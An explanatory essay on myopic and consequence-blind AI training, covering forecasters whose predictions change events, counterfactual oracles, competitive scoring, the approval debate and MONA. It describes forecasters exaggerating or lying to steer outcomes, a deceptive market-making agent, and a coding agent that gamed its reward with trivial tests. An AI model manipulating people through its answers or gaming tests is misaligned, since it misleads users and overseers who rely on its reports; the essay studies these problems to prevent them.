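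Suppose the reservoir forecaster puts the chance of a pipeline at 20%, and the chance that the reservoir runs dry at 10% with a pipeline and 35% without one. It answers 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.30, even if it knows that this answer will make the authority more likely to build the pipeline. It ignores that effect only when choosing its answer, so its general picture of the world can stay accurate.

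The post tests the theory on a series of imitation tasks. In each round but the last, an agent is rewarded for matching a human's action, which it already knows. If it gets all of those rounds wrong, the human copies its action in the final round, which guarantees a reward large enough to make up for the earlier losses. An ordinary causal agent therefore fails the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that its actions can't affect what the human does later, so it matches every time.

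The same assumption makes an LCDT agent useless for many jobs. It would have no reason to ask a person to open a door. If its reward is a person's approval, it is indifferent between all answers, because it assumes that none of them will change the person's reaction. A forecaster whose goal is a high score could still use LCDT if a program compared its answer with a hydrologist's separate estimate, but not if the hydrologist read and graded each answer. LCDT also makes it harder to plan over several steps, since such plans usually work by influencing one's own later decisions. The post's main hope for LCDT is therefore agents that simulate some other system.

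LCDT also depends on agents being labeled correctly. If the forecaster models the authority's staff as a physical mechanism rather than as agents, LCDT doesn't cut the causal links to them, and the forecaster can manipulate them freely. Even with correct labels, the forecaster can exploit any path that has no agent in it, such as a valve that releases water automatically when a forecast passes some threshold.

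| Route from the answer to a score | Absolute myopia | LCDT | Consequence-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program compares the answer with a recorded outcome | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An automatic valve changes the evidence used to score this answer | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| The authority's reaction changes the evidence used to score this answer | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| An automatic valve makes tomorrow's question easier | Ignored | Counts, if the goal includes tomorrow's score | Ignored |

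When the immediately scored forecaster is trained on old questions, only the first route is available, so all three definitions give the same answer about its training. Their answers differ when the questions are still unresolved.

### Do consequences count if the choice does not cause them?

In causal decision theory, an agent evaluates a choice only by what the choice causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts this causal dependence with merely evidential dependence. An agent using evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what is likely to be true given that it makes the choice, even if the choice doesn't cause it.

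This difference was behind Shah and Hubinger's coin-flip dispute over *AI safety via market making*, in which Adv earns a reward for moving M's prediction of the human's final belief. To illustrate with a single coin, suppose it shows heads and Adv has one chance to speak. The human's final belief is 1 if Adv shows the coin and 0.5 if not. If Adv always shows it, M learns to predict 1 from the start and Adv earns nothing. If Adv shows it half the time, M's best first prediction under squared error is 0.75. M then moves to 1 or 0.5, and Adv earns 0.25 either way.

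Shah's policy, the second, is advantageous only because Adv's habits have affected what M has already learned. Hubinger wanted "CDT with a myopic objective" (CDT is causal decision theory) and thought Shah was describing something closer to evidential decision theory with a myopic objective. He argued that an agent of Shah's kind could still be deceptive.

A causal Adv must treat M's first prediction as fixed, but in this small example that does not make Adv honest. If M predicts 1, staying silent moves the prediction to 0.5 and earns 0.5, so Adv stays silent. M then learns to expect silence, and Adv earns more by showing the coin. The only stable outcome is for Adv to show the coin half the time, as in Shah's policy. Hubinger's restriction does better if the exchange has no fixed end. M can then keep predicting 1 after a silence because it expects to see the coin later, so Adv earns nothing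 by staying silent.

The reservoir forecaster faces a similar question if many authorities consult it. If it answers 0.60 to one authority, that is evidence that the same system also exaggerates to others, and therefore that many pipelines will follow. A causal forecaster counts only the pipeline that this answer would cause. An evidential forecaster might count them all, and would then still have a reason to exaggerate after someone cut the path from this answer to this authority. The test at the start of this section could therefore miss that reason.

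Demski places causal decision theory closer to partial agency because it excludes influences that evidential decision theory accepts. Researchers usually define consequence-blindness in causal terms, which largely leaves out non-causal influences.

### Testing and training for the property

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, the 2023 proposal to run Krueger's prisoner's dilemma on language models, accepts that pretraining should produce a consequence-blind model but gives several ways it might not. The model might become an optimizer with its own goals, follow a decision theory that counts more than causal effects, or simply imitate people who plan ahead.

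A commenter suggested running the test in an invented language, far enough from the training text that simple imitation would not carry over. That would make imitation a less likely explanation, but a pass would also be less informative, since the model might just have failed to understand the game.

The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to build the property into training from the start. It describes a system called Scientist AI, whose core is a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world from a fixed body of data. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers but, as *AI Safety* (2026) summarizes the idea, causing those effects does not improve its training objective.

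The central requirement is that no part of training may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of releasing its answers. The word "predicted" makes this stricter than Carlsmith's rule. It seems to exclude the hydrologist who adjusts an estimate because the forecast will lead to a pipeline being built, even though nothing has happened yet. The requirement also covers the choice between versions of the system, so a company that ran twenty forecasters for a year and kept the one with the best record would violate it.

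Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to construct such an objective:

J = J_past(Q_past; data) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past contains the Predictor's beliefs about the data and the causal mechanisms behind them, and Q_future contains its forecasts. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the loss on the forecasts from changing Q_past. The Predictor would use records up to 2026 to learn how rainfall and demand affect reservoirs, then derive its forecast for 2060 from what it had learned.

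They also give a formal definition. Imagine relabelling possible futures by a rule σ that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, as when one swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has flipped. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such rule and every question the rule leaves answerable. Exact Bayesian reasoning meets this condition. If P₀ is the prior and D the data, then

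P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D),

because σ changes neither D nor any prior probability.

One of their examples is a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 for an upward step is self-fulfilling, so a forecaster could steer the number towards 3 by giving 0.75 to "up" whenever it was below 3. But up and down are mirror images, so an invariant forecaster that gives 0.75 to "up" at 2 must give 0.75 to "down" at −2. The steering forecaster gives 0.25 to "down" at −2, so it isn't invariant. A forecaster that always pushes the number back towards 0 is invariant, because its forecasts below 0 mirror its forecasts above 0.

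The definition therefore rules out steering only where the world has a suitable symmetry. The reservoir question has less symmetry. If the evidence makes "dry by 2060" 30% likely and "not dry" 70% likely, no permitted relabelling can swap them, so invariance does not directly forbid a bias towards one of them. The objective still pushes the Predictor towards 0.30, but that protection comes from accuracy rather than invariance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check from behaviour, and they have not shown that the stop-gradient objective satisfies it. Their case is theoretical, and they have no trained Predictor to test.

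They also require only the training process to meet the condition, because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. Once training ends, separate software selects which answers to release and may take consequences into account, for instance by withholding an answer that the Predictor forecasts will cause harm. So the service that delivers the forecasts can respond to their consequences even if the forecaster is consequence-blind.

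The data for a later training run may also include the observed effects of released answers. If the 2026 forecast leads someone to build a pipeline, a Predictor trained in 2030 can learn that forecasts have this effect, but its training must not reward it for using that knowledge to get more pipelines built.

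## What if the forecast changes the event?

A published forecast can help cause the event it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, recounts that Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail, hurry to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. The reservoir forecast can instead make the predicted event less likely, because a high estimate may lead the water authority to build a pipeline. LessWrong's page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls such a forecast self-refuting.

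### One bank, two forecasters

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecaster's probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and that the readers' reactions make the true probability

q = 0.2 + 0.7p.

Suppose also, for now, that the trainers wait for the outcome and use the Brier score. The expected loss is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.3p − 0.4p².

The first term on the left measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Normally a forecaster can affect only the first term, which is why the Brier score rewards honesty, but here it can affect both.

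| Published forecast | True probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

A forecaster that accounts for its own influence gives the run a probability of 1. This forecast is ten percentage points too high, but it makes the run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict.

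A forecaster that ignores its influence takes the frequency of runs as given. If it first forecasts a 0.20 chance of a run, 34% of such banks suffer runs, and the trainers refit it to 0.34. That forecast raises the frequency to 43.8%, so they refit it again. Each round closes 30% of the remaining gap to 0.667, the only forecast that is still correct after publication. Researchers call such a forecast a fixed point.

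The second forecaster is honest, and because it ignores its influence, it doesn't choose forecasts for their effect. Its forecasts still raise the chance of a run from 20% to 67%.

Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about such a system. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes Predict-O-Matic as a forecasting system, ostensibly built for accuracy, that ends up interfering with the world. The problems it lists include self-fulfilling prophecies and a nudge towards predictability. Both forecasters in the bank example are subject to self-fulfilling prophecies, but only the one that answers 1 has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

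How much harm this could do depends on what a forecast can cause. *Predicting perverse donors*, a LessWrong post, points out that a system that only predicts can still prompt people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Whether it would do so depends on how self-confirming such strange predictions are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the system can search well enough to find them.

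### When does refitting settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its influence is included, as the answer of 1 does. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when the situation it creates is held fixed, as the answer of 0.667 does.

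Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated refitting converges to a single stable model:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. In the bank example ε is 0.7, so refitting converges.

If the condition fails, refitting may never settle. In one of their examples, an event is certain if the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise. A forecast of 1 prevents the event, so the trainers refit to 0. That forecast causes the event, so they refit to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

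Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change with the outcome. For the bank, this bound is 0.7, and the actual distance, between 0.667 and 1, is about 0.33. The theorem therefore guarantees that the two models are close only when the model's influence is small.

Stability doesn't guarantee a good score either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss. If the true probability in the bank example is changed to 0.15 + 0.7p, the fixed point moves to 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected loss, and forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest, at 0.15.

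Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants adjusted three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when applicants adjusted slightly, but not when they adjusted a lot. These adjustments did not change whether applicants defaulted, so the simulation tests what happens to a model when people adapt to it, but not whether its predictions can make themselves come true.

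### Why an honest scoring rule stops rewarding honesty

Trainers would like a scoring rule that leads a forecaster to report a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it influences the event, even when the forecaster takes that influence into account. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that strictly proper rules generally don't achieve this. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world where that is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better. This happens even in worlds that dampen the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

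For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the reason takes one line of calculus. If s is the change in the true probability per unit change in the forecast, and the best answer is neither 0 nor 1, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

p − q = s(p − 0.5).

The best answer is therefore honest only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the answer is exactly 0.5.

Suppose the authority reacts to a forecast of p in a way that makes the true chance of the reservoir running dry 0.45 − 0.5p. The forecast matches the true chance at the fixed point, 0.30, where the expected loss is 0.21. But the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.35, which lowers the true chance to 0.275 and the loss to 0.205. The forecaster exaggerates the danger because a less likely drought is easier to predict. This happens to suit the authority, but the scoring rule doesn't reward the forecaster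 for keeping the reservoir full, and it would equally reward making a likely drought more certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated patterns of influence to see how large the errors get. Of the 1,000 runs, 948 finished in time. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. The best-scoring reports had a mean error of 0.100 and a median error of 0.076, and their mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Because the patterns were random and linear, these figures are not estimates for any real market or reservoir.

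For yes-or-no questions, if trainers know a limit on how strongly forecasts can influence events, they can design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the penalties become extremely uneven. Under the rule used in the proof, a mistake near 2/3 can matter exponentially more than an equal mistake near 1/2, so a trained model might become much worse at forecasting near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee is similarly uneven. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence when that influence is small.

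Restricting a forecaster to fixed points also doesn't determine which one it will report. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss of 0.09, although the bank will probably survive after one forecast and fail after the other. A forecaster that isn't restricted to fixed points can reduce its expected loss to 0.054 by reporting 1, which makes the true probability 0.946.

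One proposal is to choose each forecast as though the true probability were fixed, then update that probability and repeat. Repeated refitting and ordinary gradient descent both do this, and under suitable conditions they end at a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after it has influenced the event. So do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. Which fixed point they reach depends on where they start, not on a search for the most predictable future. This removes the incentive to steer events but leaves an important result to chance. A proposed remedy is to settle the choice in advance, for instance by always reporting the lowest probability that is a fixed point.

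### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another approach keeps the forecast's influence out of the score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and this one chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how a separate subsystem occasionally hides the answer from the users (an erasure event). The oracle always aims to predict what will happen if its answer is hidden, and the trainers score only the hidden answers.

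Suppose that saying nothing about the bank has the same effect as publishing a forecast of 0. The best hidden answer is then 0.20. If the oracle can't tell in advance which answers will be hidden, it has to answer 0.20 every time. That forecast is accurate if nobody reads it, but when the newspaper publishes it, the true probability rises to 0.34, so the forecast is 14 percentage points too low.

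This error is acceptable when the forecast is meant as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that people who ask about future risks want answers that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A water authority, for example, should want to know whether the reservoir will run dry if nobody does anything. But depositors deciding whether to move their money need to know how likely a bank run is after the forecast is published, and this oracle doesn't give them that probability.

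The design also produces few scores for training. If the subsystem hides one answer in fifty, the trainers get one score for every fifty questions. It also has to keep that answer hidden from everyone whose reaction matters, and for the reservoir it would have to do so until 2060. If a second newspaper publishes a similar oracle's forecast, hiding the first oracle's answer no longer shows what would happen without a forecast. Each oracle could then learn from the effects of the other's answers.

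One participant in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* thought the idea worthwhile but was not convinced that it removes the incentive to manipulate people. One reason for doubt is that erasure only prevents a published answer from improving the score for that question. An oracle whose goals extend to later questions could still use published answers to make those questions easier. The design therefore works only if the oracle is already myopic between episodes.

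Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain. This rules out elaborate manipulative messages, but even a very short answer can influence the event. If the bank's forecaster may answer only 0.25 or 0.75, its expected loss is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.20 for the second, so it still has a reason to choose 0.75, which makes a run more likely.

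### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses competition to remove the incentive. Its main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Refitting never settles, because a forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, while after a forecast of 20% the patient gets no extra care and the chance returns to 90%.

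A forecaster that accounts for its influence on the outcome answers exactly 0.70. The patient gets no extra care and probably dies, and the expected Brier loss is only 0.13. With a forecast just above 0.70, most of these patients would survive, but the expected loss would be about 0.41.

The unit could instead ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take, so that each forecast already accounts for its reaction. But this allows a different kind of manipulation. If the forecaster honestly gives 0.90 without extra care and 0.20 with it, the unit provides the care, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.16. If it falsely gives 0.95 with extra care, the unit withholds the care, and the expected loss on the honest 0.90 is 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because the unit never provides the care. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes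 alike can prevent this with a single forecaster if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's score. A more predictable outcome then helps everyone equally, so no forecaster gains by causing it. Suppose both forecast 0.95 with extra care. The unit withholds the care and the forecasters tie. If one switches to the honest forecast of 0.20, and the unit believes the more favourable forecast for each action, it provides the care. The honest forecaster's loss is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.7225, so each forecaster can gain by abandoning the shared lie.

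The main theorem is that, with this scoring and a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all forecasters are honest about that action. A second theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

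The same scoring also helps in the bank case, which is harder because thousands of depositors react and no single decision-maker chooses an action. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts. If both are 1, the true probability is 0.90 and the forecasters tie. If one drops to 0.90, the average falls to 0.95 and the true probability to 0.865, so the lower forecast is closer to the truth and wins. The only stable pair of forecasts is 0.667 and 0.667, so competition leads to the honest forecast, though that forecast is still self-fulfilling.

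Hudson's theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. A forecaster that knows more than its rival about one action has a reason to get that action chosen, because its lead over the rival will be larger there. Two copies of one model would know the same things, but for the theorems to apply, each would also have to treat the other's answers as fixed, even though they are likely to answer alike.

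To test the idea, Hudson trained small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let training reward them for influencing the decision-maker. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about whichever action was chosen but much less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When the networks competed under zero-sum scoring, they became more accurate about both the chosen action and the others. In another experiment, competition between two slightly different predictions from one network reduced manipulation it had already learned, and did so faster than removing the reward for influence. The networks were tiny, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a language-model forecaster.

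### What changes when the score is immediate

So far the trainers have mostly waited to see whether the run happened before scoring the forecast. If they score it immediately instead, the forecaster's best answer depends on what they compare the forecast with.

Training a forecaster on old questions removes its influence on the outcomes. If 20% of comparable banks suffered runs when nobody published such forecasts, 0.20 is the best answer whether or not the forecaster counts its influence. But the influence can return between rounds of training. If the newspaper publishes the 0.20 and next year's training data include the banks affected by that forecast, retraining will raise the forecast to 0.34, and later rounds will bring it close to 0.667, even though no single round rewards the forecaster for causing bank runs. For forecasts about reservoirs in 2060, each round would take decades.

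Good behaviour on old questions also doesn't show what a forecaster will do once people act on its answers. Hudson lists four ways that forecasters might come to count their influence:

- a model that searches for the answer with the best expected score;
- selection by something other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or economic competition;
- generalization from historical data to a setting where the model can affect outcomes;
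- a powerful model that developers build without gradient-based training.

The third is most relevant to systems like Turtel and colleagues' forecaster, which learned from resolved questions. On such questions, a model that aims for a low loss and a model that simply reports its evidence would give the same answers. They would differ only on questions that are still open, where the forecast could affect the outcome.

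If a judge sees the forecast, it can influence the judge's estimate. Suppose the trainers score the forecast against a market price, and traders who have read the forecast set that price at the true probability, 0.2 + 0.7p. The squared distance between forecast and price is (0.3p − 0.2)², which is zero at p = 0.667. Even a forecaster that takes its influence into account should now report this fixed point. It no longer gains by making the event more certain, because its score depends only on how closely it matches the price.

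A small change to the scoring brings the incentive back. Some trainers might treat the price as the chance of a run and calculate the expected Brier score from it, which adds price × (1 − price) to the loss. This extra term doesn't affect the best forecast if the price is fixed, but when the price responds to the forecast, the term rewards moving the price toward 0 or 1, and the best answer is 1 again. In training like Levy's, the price can't respond as long as traders never see the model's answers.

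Squared distance gives every fixed point a perfect score, so if there are several, such as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the trainers don't control which one the forecaster reports. A judge who defers to the forecaster makes this problem worse, because every answer then gets a perfect score.

Scoring against the system's own later forecast gives similar results. If the later forecast accurately reflects the readers' reaction, the squared distance between the two forecasts is again zero at 0.667. Sutton's method also treats the later forecast as a constant when it adjusts the earlier one, so it ignores the influence and moves toward the fixed point in small steps. But it still compares the last forecast in each sequence with the real outcome, and a forecaster that accounts for its influence has a reason to answer 1 for that forecast.

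| What the trainers use for the bank forecast | Best answer if the forecaster counts its influence | Where refitting ends if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old questions from before such forecasts | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only outcomes where nobody read the answer | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared distance to a price set after publication | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Expected Brier score calculated from that price | 1 | 0.667 |
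| The run itself | 1 | 0.667 |

### Is the steering forecaster myopic?

The forecaster that answers 1 is myopic by the episode definition as long as it optimizes only its score on the current question. It is also myopic by the per-step definition, since it maximizes its only score. Demski saw this gap in absolute myopia, since steering towards an easy answer sacrifices no other score.

Hubinger reaches a different conclusion in a footnote to *AI safety via market making*, writing that pure prediction is "not inherently myopic" because whether a prediction is true can depend on the prediction itself. He says a predictor can be myopic and still predict well if it behaves like a counterfactual oracle rather than a Predict-O-Matic. In the bank example, such a predictor would answer 0.20 rather than 1. Yet the essay's models only have to minimize their loss at each step, and answering 1 does that.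 The footnote therefore makes sense only under a stricter definition of myopia, such as Hubinger's own, which requires the system's goal to concern its output and not the output's effects.

Berglund handles the conflict by using two terms. An appendix to *Non-myopia stories* describes steering through self-fulfilling prophecies as a variation of non-myopia, but then treats myopia and consequence-blindness as separate limits. The forecaster that answers 1 can therefore be myopic, but it is not consequence-blind. This usage seems clearer because it doesn't suggest that a shorter time horizon would stop the steering. A run that began minutes after publication would create the same incentive.

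The forecaster that settles at 0.667 passes both of Berglund's tests, even though its answer more than triples the chance of a run. It uses evidence about how readers have reacted to earlier forecasts, but does not choose its answer in order to produce a reaction. It would not be cognitively myopic if it reasoned about the coming run.

One way to separate the two forecasters is to tell them that the newspaper will print 0.667 whatever they answer. The true probability is then 0.667, so the honest forecaster keeps its answer, while the one that counts its influence drops from 1 to 0.667. Hiding the answer from readers, as in the causal-path test, works less well because both forecasters should drop to 0.20 if they know that nobody will read it.

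## Is a short-term score that contains a long-term forecast really short-term?

A discount factor of 0 makes a learner ignore later rewards, but trainers can still include a prediction of those rewards in the current reward. Suppose a system that manages a reservoir can either repair a leaking dam (action A) or sell surplus water (action B). The repair earns a reward of 0 this year and 10 next year. The sale earns 3 this year and 0 afterwards.

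| Action | Reward now | Reward later | Forecast of the total, paid now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the dam | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B: sell the water | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A far-sighted learner with γ = 1 compares the totals and repairs the dam. A learner with γ = 0 compares 0 with 3 and sells the water. But if the trainers immediately reward the second learner according to an accurate forecast of the total, it compares 10 with 3 and also repairs the dam, even though its training is still per-step myopic.

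### Converting one kind of feedback into the other

Richard Ngo generalized this in 2020, in an argument against myopic training. He wrote the immediate score as M(s, a), the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. To turn ordinary rewards into approval, the trainers set M to the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible afterwards, which is called the optimal Q-function. To turn approval into ordinary rewards, they use

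R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the situation that follows. In the example, with γ = 1, repairing the dam leads to a situation worth 10, so its reward now is 10 − 10 = 0. Selling the water leads to a situation worth nothing, so its reward is 3 − 0 = 3. These are the rewards in the first column of the table.

Every immediate score therefore has a far-sighted counterpart under which the same behaviour is best. Ngo concluded that myopic training does not inherently affect whether a system plans dangerously. If a far-sighted learner has to plan to find large rewards, a myopic one has to do the same planning to work out which actions will get high approval.

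Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that this proves too much. If the supervisor picked every approval value at random, the formula would still produce a matching reward, but an agent that follows random approval has no tendency to gather power or resources. Turner thought any argument about approval has to account for how the supervisor arrives at it.

The reservoir forecaster supports Turner's point. Suppose a hydrologist writes down 0.25 without seeing the forecaster's answer of 0.30, so the answer scores −0.0025. If the answer doesn't affect the next question, and the best possible score on that question is 0, the formula gives a reward of −0.0025 − 0, the same as the original score. The conversion works, but the far-sighted counterpart has no long-term incentive either.

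Now suppose the hydrologist scores each answer by the chance that it will leave the reservoir full in 2060. In an earlier example, an answer of 0.30 left a 70% chance of survival, and an answer of 0.60 raised it to 90% by frightening the authority into building a pipeline. These answers score 0.70 and 0.90, so a forecaster with γ = 0 exaggerates. Like the previous method, this one gives an immediate score that contains a thirty-four-year forecast. But the previous method used a forecast about the reservoir, while this one uses a forecast of how the answer will affect it, and only this kind of forecast makes a short-term score long-term in effect. Carlsmith's supervisor, who predicts how many gold coins an action will yield, uses the same kind.

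### The 2020 debate over approval

Ngo's main complaint was that approval takes more work to give than ordinary rewards. With ordinary rewards, a supervisor only has to recognize a good result, and the training algorithm works out which actions led to it. With approval, the supervisor has to judge each action before its results are known. When an agent sends an email, for example, a supervisor using ordinary rewards can give the action 0 and wait for the reply. Ngo estimated that having to understand the merits of each move would have delayed AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by years or decades.

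To judge actions well enough to train a competitive agent, a supervisor must forecast their long-term results. Ngo argued that this brings back the dangers that myopic training was meant to avoid. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, is swayed by the predicted propaganda, and approves. If the supervisor can't predict the book in that much detail, he thought, they also can't train agents for tasks where details matter, such as choosing nuts and bolts for a rocket months in advance.

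Rohin Shah agreed that approval is harder to give, that perfect approval could be converted into perfect rewards, and that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. In defence of approval, he argued that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best option, while small errors in approval probably can't. He cited an experiment in which an agent learned to drive a racing boat in circles because circling collected more points than finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

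Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent is rewarded for the number of berries it collects, it has reason to acquire power, since power helps it get more. It also has this reason if it is rewarded by a supervisor who approves of whatever seems likely to produce berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world for berries. Ngo thought a supervisor who noticed the agent doing this could penalize it just as well in the first case, by lowering its reward.

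They eventually agreed that their dispute was over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people often do, through habits and rules of thumb. He also expected the overseer, which could be a person assisted by other AI systems, to be more capable than the agent.

Shah also suggested letting the supervisor watch a whole sequence of actions before approving each one. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and pointed out that if the first ten actions manipulate the supervisor into admiring the result, the supervisor will approve of all ten, just as ordinary training would have rewarded them. The same would happen if the water authority waited to see a forecast's effects before judging it.

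### Imitating someone who plans ahead

Much of the discussion concerned HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealized process that Paul Christiano had proposed. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies. A hydrologist asked about 2060 could pass the rainfall question to one copy and the demand question to another, and the rainfall copy could ask others about storms and snowmelt. Nobody can run this tree of copies at full size, so the hope is to train a model to imitate its answers.

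Hubinger saw this as an exception to Ngo's argument. The overseer produces their own answer, and a formula measures how far the model's answer is from it. Nobody judges what the model's answer would cause, so a manipulative answer gains nothing unless the overseer would have given it too. The hydrologist who writes down 0.25 before seeing the forecast is a simple example of such an overseer. Ngo called the point reasonable but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods.

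Demski doubted that imitating a far-sighted process should count as myopic. He saw no significant difference between Q-learning and training to imitate a Q-learner, while Hubinger thought the resulting systems could still differ internally. For imitating HCH, Hubinger wanted a model that tries to match each answer as closely as possible. A model that tried to lower its total error over many episodes might give simpler answers to make its later imitation easier.

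Demski then proposed a test based on Shah's claim, under which training counts as myopic only if small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. Imitating a trustworthy HCH passes if errors on different questions are independent, since a mistake about snowmelt then stays small. It fails if errors spread through the tree, so that one wrong conclusion about what people value distorts many of the answers that depend on it. Demski said he didn't know how to turn this into a definition.

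### Where the equivalence breaks down

The two learners in the dam example choose the same action only while the forecast is accurate. Suppose another action, C, yields 0 now and 100 later, by a route the supervisor hasn't noticed. A far-sighted learner that tries C often enough discovers the 100 and switches to C. The supervisor forecasts 0 for C, so a learner rewarded according to the forecast keeps repairing the dam.

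If the 100 comes from a better way of storing water, the myopic learner has missed a real improvement. If it comes from a faulty meter that counts the same water many times, the supervisor's ignorance has kept the learner from exploiting the fault. Ngo acknowledged that the two kinds of training diverge when an agent can tamper with its feedback, because only a far-sighted agent seeks out situations where it can do so, but he thought agents were unlikely to stumble on such opportunities during training.

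MONA, the training method from 2025 that rewards each step with an overseer's prediction of its later usefulness, relies on this gap. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish "foresight-via-reward", which comes from the overseer's judgement, from "foresight-via-optimization", which comes from training on the rewards that actually follow. MONA keeps the first and removes the second. Its agent maximizes

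r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward for the step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this equivalence: if the approval equals the expected value of what follows under the best possible policy, MONA finds the same optimum as ordinary training. If the approval instead reflects what an expert would achieve from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert, by the measured reward. MONA can therefore do better than plain imitation, and it is safer than ordinary training only where the overseer's forecast leaves something out.

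### Testing it on code and a gridworld

In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Another language model rated the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This second stage counted ten times as much as the first.

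This arrangement lets the model cheat in two steps. It can write correct but trivial tests, such as several whose right answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. Ordinary training and MONA use the same scores, but the reward for the program also reinforces the choice of tests only under ordinary training.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced the cheat. Its agents earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, as judged by separate, high-quality tests that the agents had never seen. The setup was somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already so good at such problems that the researchers had to tell it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. MONA also stopped the two-step cheat in the loan experiment described earlier.

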